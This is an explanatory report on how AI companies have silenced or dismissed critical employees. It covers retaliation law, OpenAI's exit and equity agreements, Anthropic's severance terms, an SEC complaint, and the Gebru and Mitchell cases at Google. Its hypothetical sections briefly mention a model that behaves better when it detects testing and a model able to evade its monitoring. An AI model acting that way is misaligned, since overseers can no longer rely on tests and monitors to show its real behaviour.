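# Suppression of safety research and dismissal of critical employees at AI companies

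## What counts as suppression or retaliation, and how a claim can be tested

Employees of several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, have said that their employer dismissed them, pressured them or bound them to silence because they criticised it. Some have also said that managers blocked or softened research whose findings were awkward for the business. The companies usually reply that they were enforcing rules on confidentiality, conduct or research quality. Both accounts often fit the publicly known facts, and outsiders seldom see the internal records that would decide between them. So it helps to define the accusation, and the evidence that would count for or against it, before looking at any particular case.

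### What insiders know, and what a company may keep secret

A company that trains an AI model can use it internally before selling it, or without ever selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal use with public release. Once customers have a model, their complaints, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors all produce information about it. A model that only staff use produces none of this outside information, and a regulator cannot reliably find out that it exists unless the company discloses it. It may also run with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that have permission to alter code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer, also argues that a company that skips systematic testing before internal use will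 tend to discover a model's faults only after something has gone wrong. The primer acknowledges that this is speculative, given how little outsiders can see. If it is right, employees will be the first to see those faults.

The gap between what AI companies and outsiders know about AI systems may widen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, wrote that companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked, but only weak obligations to share it with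 governments.

An employee who is close to the evidence can still be wrong about it. Someone on a testing team may see an alarming result and never hear that another team fixed the problem a week later.

A company has good reason to keep some of what its employees know secret. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A description of an unrepaired security flaw shows an attacker how to exploit it. Training methods are trade secrets that competitors would use, and users' conversations contain personal data. *A Right to Warn* accepts much of this. It supports protecting trade secrets and having staff raise concerns first through an anonymous internal and regulatory process, once an adequate one exists.

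The same document often contains both a legitimate secret and an embarrassing fact. For example, a test report showing that a model can evade its monitoring may also describe exactly how it does so. An employer can therefore cite confidentiality in many disputes, and will often be partly right.

### Five forms of suppression

Dismissal for criticism is the plainest form of retaliation. Employment in the United States is usually at-will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. In California, either side can end a job that has no specified term by giving notice (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). According to NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, every state except Montana presumes that employment is at-will, while most other countries allow dismissal only for cause. An American AI company therefore does not ordinarily have to show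 that it had a good reason for a dismissal, and even an unfair dismissal can be lawful.

The main exception is retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer imposes because a person raised a concern. Even then, the law applies only if the person made a protected disclosure, a report that the law shields because of its content and its recipient. If an engineer tells a journalist that the company tests its models too little, and no statute requires more testing, the engineer may have no protection, however sound the complaint. The *Right to Warn* signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to a second weakness, that protections are generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build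 most of the large models.

Pressure short of dismissal is harder to see from outside. The EEOC, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, gives a usable test in its *Questions and Answers* on retaliation: whether an employer's action might deter a reasonable person from complaining. Its examples include lowered evaluations, transfers to less prestigious work, the removal of supervisory duties and unjustified extra scrutiny. Even leaving someone out of a weekly training lunch can qualify if the lunch helps people advance in their careers. Petty slights do not qualify, and one court held that a temporary move from an office to a cubicle did not either. Cutting off a researcher's access to a model or removing them from a project could clearly meet the test. Forcing a resignation by deliberately making the job unbearable in response to a complaint can also count as retaliation.

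A company can also use contracts to silence people without dismissing or demoting them. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal an employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even when the criticism rests on public information, which makes it much harder to justify than an NDA as a way to protect secrets. The company may back such terms by threatening to take away vested equity, the shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. Contracts are useful as evidence because someone can produce the document and others can read its terms.

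A company may also block or alter research, and the author may keep their job, salary and equity throughout. Many companies require research to pass an internal publication review before release, and reviewers may have sound reasons to hold a paper back, such as a weak method or instructions for attacking the product. An outsider testing a claim of suppression would want to see the drafts and the reviewers' comments, and to know whether papers that flattered the company had to meet the same standard.

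Finally, a company may give safety teams too little staff or computing power to do their research. This form of suppression is the hardest to prove, because every company has limited resources and some team always gets less than it wanted. A company's failure to provide a specific amount it promised is stronger evidence than a team's complaint that it received too little.

People often confuse cutting a safety team's resources, firing employees for speaking out, and restricting their speech by contract. The confusion helps both companies and their critics. Proof that a company cut a safety team's computing budget is only weak evidence that it later dismissed the team's leader for complaining. A company can also truthfully say it has never fired anyone for speaking out and still have contracts that restrict what employees can say.

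Any of the five can produce a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished stay silent because they fear they would be. This effect depends little on the employer's motive. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. The company said the researchers had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a dismissal for good cause can still frighten the remaining employees if they cannot tell what the cause was.

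### Questions to ask of a disputed dismissal

OSHA, the workplace-safety agency of the US Labor Department, also investigates retaliation complaints under a range of federal laws, and its manual for investigators is a useful guide to what to ask. An investigator looks for four things: the employee did something the law protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took some action against the employee, and the protected act helped cause that action. How strong the causal link must be varies from one law to another. In a public dispute, the dismissal itself is rarely in doubt, so the disagreement is about its cause. The employee says that the company's explanation is a pretext, a stated reason that conceals the real one. OSHA requires its investigators to test for this, and most of the test can also be used when no statute protects the criticism.

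Testing a claim starts with what the employee said and to whom. A memo to a manager, a complaint to a regulator and a file sent to a reporter expose different secrets and fall under different laws. It also matters who in the company knew about the criticism, because a manager who had never heard of it could not have been punishing it. However, OSHA does not clear an employer merely because the person who signed the dismissal letter was unaware of the complaint. If a supervisor recommended the dismissal out of hostility to the complaint, the agency attributes that motive to the decision-maker as well, under what lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory.

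A short gap between criticism and dismissal suggests a connection, particularly if nothing happened in between that would justify the dismissal. But timing is weaker evidence at an AI company, because safety researchers criticise plans as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will closely follow some criticism. An employee who expects to be dismissed can also hurry to complain first. A change in the employer's behaviour is stronger evidence, such as a bad review in the month after a critical memo when earlier reviews were good.

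One test is whether the employer gave a specific reason and kept to it. A claim that the employee sent a particular file to a particular address on a particular date can be checked, unlike "loss of confidence". It counts against the employer if the claim is false or the explanation changes. Companies often say little in public because of legal advice or concern for privacy, so vagueness in a press statement should weigh less than vagueness towards the employee. An employer may also sincerely believe in misconduct that never took place. Such a mistake is unjust to the employee but is not a pretext, which is one reason OSHA tells investigators to ask about "actual but mistaken belief".

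Testing a claim also means checking whether the rule the employee is accused of breaking existed in writing before the conduct, and whether an employee could have known what it required. OSHA warns that employers can manipulate vague rules such as "work carefully", because almost any accident breaks them. A duty to use good judgement with sensitive information has the same defect. OSHA's investigators also check whether the employer followed its own disciplinary steps. If a company's handbook promises a warning first, dismissing a critic without one needs an explanation.

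The best test is probably to compare how the company treated other people who broke the same rule. If colleagues did the same thing and received a reminder, or nothing, the rule does not explain the dismissal. If employees who had never criticised anything also lost their jobs for the same breach, the comparison can clear the employer. The people compared must have similar seniority and have handled similar material. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because companies do not publish disciplinary records.

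An employer can still discipline a critic for poor work or misconduct, as the EEOC tells employees who complain of discrimination. Cases are harder to judge when the critic did break a rule and the employer also welcomed the excuse to punish them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI company finds that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. On 3 March she writes to 200 colleagues that the planned release date leaves no time to investigate. On 10 March she emails her results to a third-party evaluator under contract with the company. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents. One page of the file she sends describes an unreleased training method. Company policy forbids staff to send "sensitive material" outside without approval, which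 she did not seek. On 21 March the company dismisses her under that policy. She and the company agree on all of these facts.

Her supporters will say that she lost her job eighteen days after embarrassing the management, for talking to people the company itself had hired, under a rule that never defined "sensitive". The company will say that she gave away a trade secret without permission and that it acted within eleven days. Both accounts fit all the facts. The timing doesn't help decide between them, even though it sounds damning, because a dismissal on 21 March is about as likely under either.

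In this hypothetical case, four of her teammates had also sent the same evaluator comparable details without approval in the previous year. Their managers knew and gave each of them a friendly reminder. None of the four had criticised a release. If the company was simply enforcing its rule, the chance of four reminders followed by a dismissal might be 1 in 20. If it was punishing her for the memo, the chance might be 3 in 5. The second figure is twelve times the first, so a reader who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour retaliation by twelve to one. The numbers are made up, but they show why one good comparison can be stronger evidence than many suggestive dates.

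Further evidence could still change the outcome. If the company had warned all staff in writing in February, after a leak, that any further unapproved transfer of training details would mean dismissal, the old reminders would prove very little. But a draft of her dismissal letter dated 5 March, before she sent the file, would be close to decisive for her. Such evidence is kept in mailboxes and personnel systems, and it tends to come out only if somebody sues.

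### Which cases become public

The disputes that outsiders hear about are an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out employees who accepted a settlement and promised silence, and those who were too frightened to raise a concern. Six of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously.

Official statistics cannot show how many retaliation claims are true. In the 2023 fiscal year, OSHA recorded 3,649 determinations on retaliation complaints from all industries. It upheld 23 and dismissed 2,154, while complainants withdrew 562 and 868 ended in settlements. Counting only the upheld complaints gives a retaliation rate below 1 per cent, and adding the settlements raises it to about 24 per cent. Neither figure is right, because an employer may settle a baseless claim to save on legal fees, and a real victim may lose for lack of documents.

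Collections of well-known cases have a different bias. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that between 57 and 67 per cent had suffered retaliation. They acknowledge that their sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out workers who were too afraid to report. It probably also leaves out those who reported a problem, saw the employer fix it and went back to work, because such cases don't make the news. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than theirs.

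Selection effects also apply to accusers. Anyone fired for good cause has a reason to allege retaliation, because the claim may bring a payment and a prospective employer will look more kindly on a whistleblower than on a careless leaker. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studied a similar problem in a laboratory game. An employer could break the rules, an employee could report the employer, and a prosecutor could decide whether to investigate. Employers earned more by dismissing unproductive employees. In one version, filing a report protected the employee from dismissal, which gave unproductive employees a motive to report employers who had done nothing wrong.

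Protection increased the reporting of real misconduct, but prosecutors became less responsive to reports, and the improvements in detection and deterrence that the theory predicted did not appear. Unfounded claims explained only part of this. The game involved small sums and reports that employees made before any dismissal, so its results can't show how many dismissed AI researchers are exaggerating. A company that dismisses a critic also has an interest in how the dismissal is described, because it would rather be seen as having dismissed a rule-breaker.

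## What exit agreements and confidentiality terms say

Outsiders rarely see the contracts that require former employees to stay silent, because the contracts' own terms are often confidential. OpenAI's became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox obtained hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI first sent resigning employees a letter. In the 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) confirmed the end date, explained final pay and health cover, and told anyone with vested "units", its share-like form of equity, to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. Employers often ask for one but usually offer extra money in exchange.

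The power to take the units came from an earlier contract, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company for staff equity. Section 7.5(c) cut a departing member's units to zero unless they signed a general release within 60 days, in a form acceptable to the company. OpenAI put the ban on criticism in the release it then gave the employee to sign, not in this section.

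Under paragraph 1 of that release, the employee keeps the units they have already earned and gets nothing more. In return, they give up their claims against OpenAI, including for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allows. Paragraph 14 forbids disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI, its officers or its investors, made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Piper (2024), who broke the story in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, described this as a ban for life because it has no end date. Under paragraph 10, the employee must also keep the terms secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. A former employee who told a reporter "I promised not to criticise them" would therefore break the agreement. If OpenAI proves a breach, paragraph 11 entitles it to damages, its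 legal costs and the return of the equity.

Despite the 60-day period, paragraph 24 made the release void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Vox found two cases in which OpenAI held people to the shorter deadline. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

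OpenAI could also put pressure on people less visibly, by controlling who could sell their shares. Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on the stock market, so they wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let management decide who could take part and at what price. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. Units that their owner can't sell may be worth very little. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. In June 2024 it changed its rules so that former and current staff could sell on equal terms.

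The Aestas agreement also allowed the company to expel a former employee from the scheme, and then cancel their units, if it decided in good faith that their membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A former employee could not know before publishing a critical essay whether it would meet that standard.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later without signing the exit agreement. In a LessWrong discussion about compensating him, he estimated that the equity he gave up was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, including the equity. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family's net worth would have been roughly $2.35 million with the equity and $350,000 without it.

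If he signed, he would keep the units, but he could never disparage OpenAI or explain why he was silent. Signing and then speaking out was the worst option under the agreement's terms, because the company could take back the units and also claim damages and legal fees. As far as he knew, he would lose the units if he refused to sign.

Kokotajlo told the forum that, despite refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining OpenAI. He therefore could not reveal what he had seen at work, and could criticise the company only by using public information and his own judgement. He could say, for instance, that he had quit because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work). He wrote that he did not yet know what else he would want to say,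 and that he was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He later signed the *Right to Warn* letter.

It is less clear whether Kokotajlo lost the money. Piper reported that he had to surrender it, while OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even that of people who refused to sign. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI threatened to cancel his equity but never did, in which case he would still have made his decision believing the money was gone.

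### The apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in a post that Vox quoted. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it. He wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

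Vox then published the signature pages, which showed that Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, with its cancellation clause, on 10 April 2023, and that Kwon had signed the exit letter. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew of the clause, because chief executives sign long contracts drafted by their lawyers, and the clause is deep inside one, in section 7.5(c). Kwon's position is harder to defend because the letter is short and its warning about vested units is in plain English. Altman did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents, and Kwon sent an apology.

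In a 23 May memo to former employees, which CNBC (2024) saw, OpenAI promised that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, and that it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. It also removed non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. It did not release former employees from mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) accordingly reported that the company was releasing a majority of former employees. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson left out this exception, telling reporters that the company had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

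The duty of confidentiality survived in full and covers "proprietary information", which the release defines broadly enough to include operational procedures, staffing and practices. The waiver was also weak in legal form, because paragraph 19 lets the parties amend the release only in a signed writing, and OpenAI told some former staff only by email that it did "not intend to enforce" the terms.

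OpenAI sent a narrower message to people who had left before 2019. One recipient, who had worked there in 2017, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, that the company had released them from the non-disparagement clause but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. They could not tell anyone they were free to speak until they asked human resources for permission and got it.

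The same post estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported a release. It suggested that OpenAI might not have written to everyone. Piper disagreed in the comments. She wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo had later told her they had been released, that many others had confirmed the same, and that she had heard from nobody the company had left out except people with mutual agreements. Her evidence is better than the public count, because most people have no reason to announce a private email.

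### Whether the clauses kept people quiet

A contract like OpenAI's proves that the company had the power to punish criticism, not that it used that power or that anyone stayed silent because of it. Piper's articles document threats and describe people who signed under pressure, but they describe no lawsuit against a critic.

Some former staff have said the clause affected them less than its wording would suggest. One who had signed wrote under the LessWrong post that fear of financial penalties had never influenced their decisions. They had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice was that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. They thought signing had probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They also wrote that many researchers,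 themselves included, had felt unable to criticise the companies openly. They attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements, informal penalties such as less willingness to collaborate or trouble for colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts.

This is the recollection of one person who commented publicly, and the people most afraid of the clause are the least likely to have joined that discussion. Still, it fits the wording of the contracts. A non-disparagement clause adds to an NDA only when the criticism is based on public information, and an insider's most damaging criticism usually relies on confidential information.

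The secrecy term did a different kind of harm, because outsiders who knew nothing of the agreements could take a former employee's silence for approval. The LessWrong post listed at least 12 former OpenAI staff working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations, some of them in government institutes. It argued that nobody could trust them to judge OpenAI while they might be under a secret promise not to criticise it. Several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Another former employee, who had been under one of the agreements, objected that officials and evaluators already have good reason to avoid disparaging a company in public. That is true, but the public can allow for a conflict of interest only if it knows about it, and the agreements forbade signers from disclosing this one.

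### Anthropic's severance terms

A few weeks later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started, wrote on LessWrong that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, that their routine use conflicted with its mission, and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024. He also said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

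Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to McCandlish that the last part was a lie, and that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade employees to mention the non-disparagement clause. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements. He said that everyone could now talk about having signed one, but that the company would continue to honour its existing obligations, such as mutual agreements.

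Habryka was right about this for at least one contract. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda, who worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed a non-disparagement clause that he had to keep secret. He received cash for signing and had no equity at risk. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money. When he asked for a release in 2024, Anthropic freed him from both the clause and the secrecy requirement.

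Both companies' terms imposed the same secrecy, but OpenAI's put more pressure on employees to sign. An OpenAI employee who refused stood to lose money they had already earned, whereas Nanda could have refused and been no worse off than before.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. Their lawyer then asked its chairman to investigate, in a letter that became public in July. He alleged that the agreements barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The SEC pays successful informants between 10 and 30 per cent of large penalties. He also objected that employees needed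 the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. His firm cited the SEC's own whistleblower rule, the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

The published exit release supports only part of what the whistleblowers claimed. Paragraph 5 allows an employee to file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, and paragraph 20 repeats this. Those terms are hard to reconcile with a complete ban on talking to the SEC. However, paragraph 12 forbids disclosing proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent and makes no exception for regulators, so an employee would have had to work out which paragraph prevailed. The release clearly includes a waiver of money,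 though a lawyer could argue that it covers compensation from OpenAI and not an award paid by the SEC. The whistleblowers also sent the SEC other agreements, so the release alone can't settle whether they were right.

OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency, and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that Kwon, in a letter to five senators, repeated the pledge not to enforce those terms. In a letter of 1 August, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised contracts, every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number of SEC investigations into the company.

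The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but in July 2024 the Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

### What the law forbids in such contracts

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including through confidentiality agreements. The SEC can enforce the rule without showing that an agreement silenced anyone. In its first case, in 2015, it penalised the engineering firm KBR over a confidentiality statement although it knew of nobody the statement had stopped. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower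 awards. In January 2024 it fined J.P. Morgan $18 million over agreements with clients.

The rule protects only reports of possible securities law violations. It covers an engineer who believes a model is dangerous if the company has misled investors about the danger, but probably not otherwise. In 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill that gap.

Since 2022, section 12964.5 of California's Government Code has required non-disparagement terms in separation agreements to state that employees may still discuss workplace conduct that is unlawful or that they have reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also give employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met the second requirement. Its published release appears to fail the first, because it has exceptions for agencies, court orders, labour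 rights and sexual harassment but no general statement about unlawful acts. The section exempts settlements of claims that an employee has already filed, though a separate California law protects people's freedom to disclose the facts of harassment and discrimination cases. Fortune (2024) named New Jersey and Rhode Island among other states that had limited non-disparagement terms or were considering it, and noted that employers can already sue for defamation over outright lies.

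In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks federal labour law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, because employees have a right to discuss their working conditions with each other and with outsiders. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on the ruling, which weakened enforcement but left the decision in place. Only the board or a court can overturn it, and the board lacked a quorum for most of 2025. The ruling does not protect supervisors or managers, so it would not help the head of a safety team.

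These rules protect reports of illegal conduct and discussion of working conditions, but none gives a former employee a general right to criticise the company. A company that clearly exempted such reports and discussion from its exit agreement could probably still have paid a departing researcher not to call its lawful safety testing inadequate.

### Contracts and equity since 2025

Less evidence is available about later contracts than about those leaked in 2024. OpenAI has published its *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, which binds job applicants to arbitration, a private hearing that takes the place of a court case. The 2024 exit release also required disputes to go to arbitration, so the emails and personnel files needed to test a retaliation claim are less likely to become public.

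Non-compete clauses stop a former employee from joining a competitor for a set period. Nearly all of them are unenforceable in California, wherever the employee signed, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have large operations there. Paragraph 11 of OpenAI's release mentions "non-competition" obligations, but none of its numbered paragraphs sets one out. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some DeepMind staff in Britain had paid non-competes lasting six months, or a year for some senior researchers. Google replied that it used them selectively to protect legitimate interests. A non-compete does not stop a former employee from criticising the company, but it makes resigning in protest harder for anyone who wants to keep working in the field. British law voids any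 contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

Some AI companies have shortened the time before new staff own any equity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its waiting period from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait. It also reports that xAI had shortened its own waiting period over the summer. OpenAI said it wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also means that someone who resigns in the first few months forfeits less equity.

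Anthropic employees still had to wait six months to earn equity in September 2026, according to Coxon, an employee who resigned after four months and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon lost equity he had not yet earned, which ordinarily happens when someone leaves early and is unlike the threat Kokotajlo faced. But he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and such a stake can be difficult to sell. Fortune's *I'm just stuck* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. People in that position have a financial reason not to damage the company's reputation, even if they never signed an agreement not to criticize it.

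## Disputed dismissals at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, 2020 to 2025

Kokotajlo left OpenAI by choice, and he and the company disagreed over what he could say afterwards. Other critics lost their jobs against their will. In the first case to attract wide attention, at Google in 2020, the company and the employee disagree about whether the employee resigned.

### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

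Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she wrote the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several Google colleagues. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that produces likely-sounding text without understanding it. Bender gave a draft to journalists, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the paper's four main criticisms of large language models.

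The first concern was carbon emissions. The draft cited a 2019 estimate that training one model, using an automated search for the best design, produced about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five average American cars over their lifetimes. A single training run of BERT, the model behind Google's search engine, produced roughly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The second concern was that companies train the models on more internet text than anyone can properly check. This text contains racist and sexist language and under-represents people with little access to the internet. The third was that work on ever larger models drew effort away from systems that might actually understand language, or that could learn from smaller, carefully chosen data. The fourth was that fluent text fools people. Bender and her co-authors gave the example of a Palestinian man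 whom police arrested in 2017 after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The paper surveyed published research and had 128 references. The dispute was about its quality and how Google had reviewed it. Google did not accuse its authors of revealing secrets.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the authors had shared the paper internally one day before a conference deadline, although the company required two weeks. He said someone had then approved it and the authors had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published both emails in full.

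In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, called Gebru into a video meeting, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). Gebru said the invitation arrived about two and a half hours beforehand and did not include the meeting's purpose. Kacholia told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Dissenting Google employees said executives gave the authors a choice between retracting the paper and removing their names from it, in a post summarised by Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. When Gebru asked who had objected and why, she learned that her manager could read her a confidential feedback document, but that she could not know who had written it. She sent a detailed response, which she said the company ignored.

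Gebru then emailed the company a list of conditions for staying. According to Dean, these included being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and the exact feedback each had given, and she wrote that she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in her division. In that email, she described the order to retract the paper as silencing, told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

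Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not meet the conditions and was accepting Gebru's resignation. She added that the job should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Google cut off Gebru's work email while she was still on holiday. On 2 December she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out.

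Gebru says that Google dismissed her. She wrote that she had asked for "simple conditions" and had said she would discuss a last date after her holiday. Google says that she resigned when it refused an ultimatum. Dean said, for example, that the paper described the environmental cost of large models but left out later research on making them more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias but left out recent work on reducing it.

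Both sides accept that Google ordered the retraction, that Gebru set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving, and that Google ended her employment earlier than she had offered. "Resignation" is a poor description because Gebru had proposed to negotiate a date and Google chose one without her. Google also cited her email to colleagues criticizing the company as a reason. This does not mean Google had to keep her. A manager who threatens to leave risks the employer agreeing, and an employer with no objection to her research could still be annoyed that she told colleagues to give up on diversity work.

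Dean's criticism of the paper was partly fair. The draft's largest carbon figure was more than 400 times the figure for training BERT once, because it came from an unusually compute-intensive procedure. But the draft cited some research on smaller models and on measuring bias, and argued that this work had not gone far enough. A missing reference is also a normal reason to ask for changes, and Bender said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". This is one person's experience, but such comparisons can reveal a pretext. Google had also begun a separate review of papers on "sensitive topics" that year.

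The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the published authors as Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead. Outside reviewers evidently thought the paper was good enough, though they may have read a better version than Google's reviewers did.

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter within two days of Gebru's announcement. A week after the announcement, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised in an email to look into how she had left. He accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Gebru objected that he had apologised for the outcome and not for what the company had done to her.

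### Margaret Mitchell

Mitchell publicly criticised Google for its treatment of Gebru, describing a "domino effect of trauma". In January 2021, after Pichai met the leaders of historically Black colleges, she mocked the company on Twitter, suggesting it was looking for "more Black people to like you" instead of repairing the damage.

She had also been searching her work correspondence automatically for examples of discrimination against Gebru. That month she lost access to Google's network. In Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021), the company said its systems had locked her account automatically. Business Insider's *Google fires top AI ethicist 2 months after co-leader's ousting* later reported that Google had blocked her for downloading and sharing emails about Gebru's departure. Google dismissed her on 19 February after an investigation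 of about a month.

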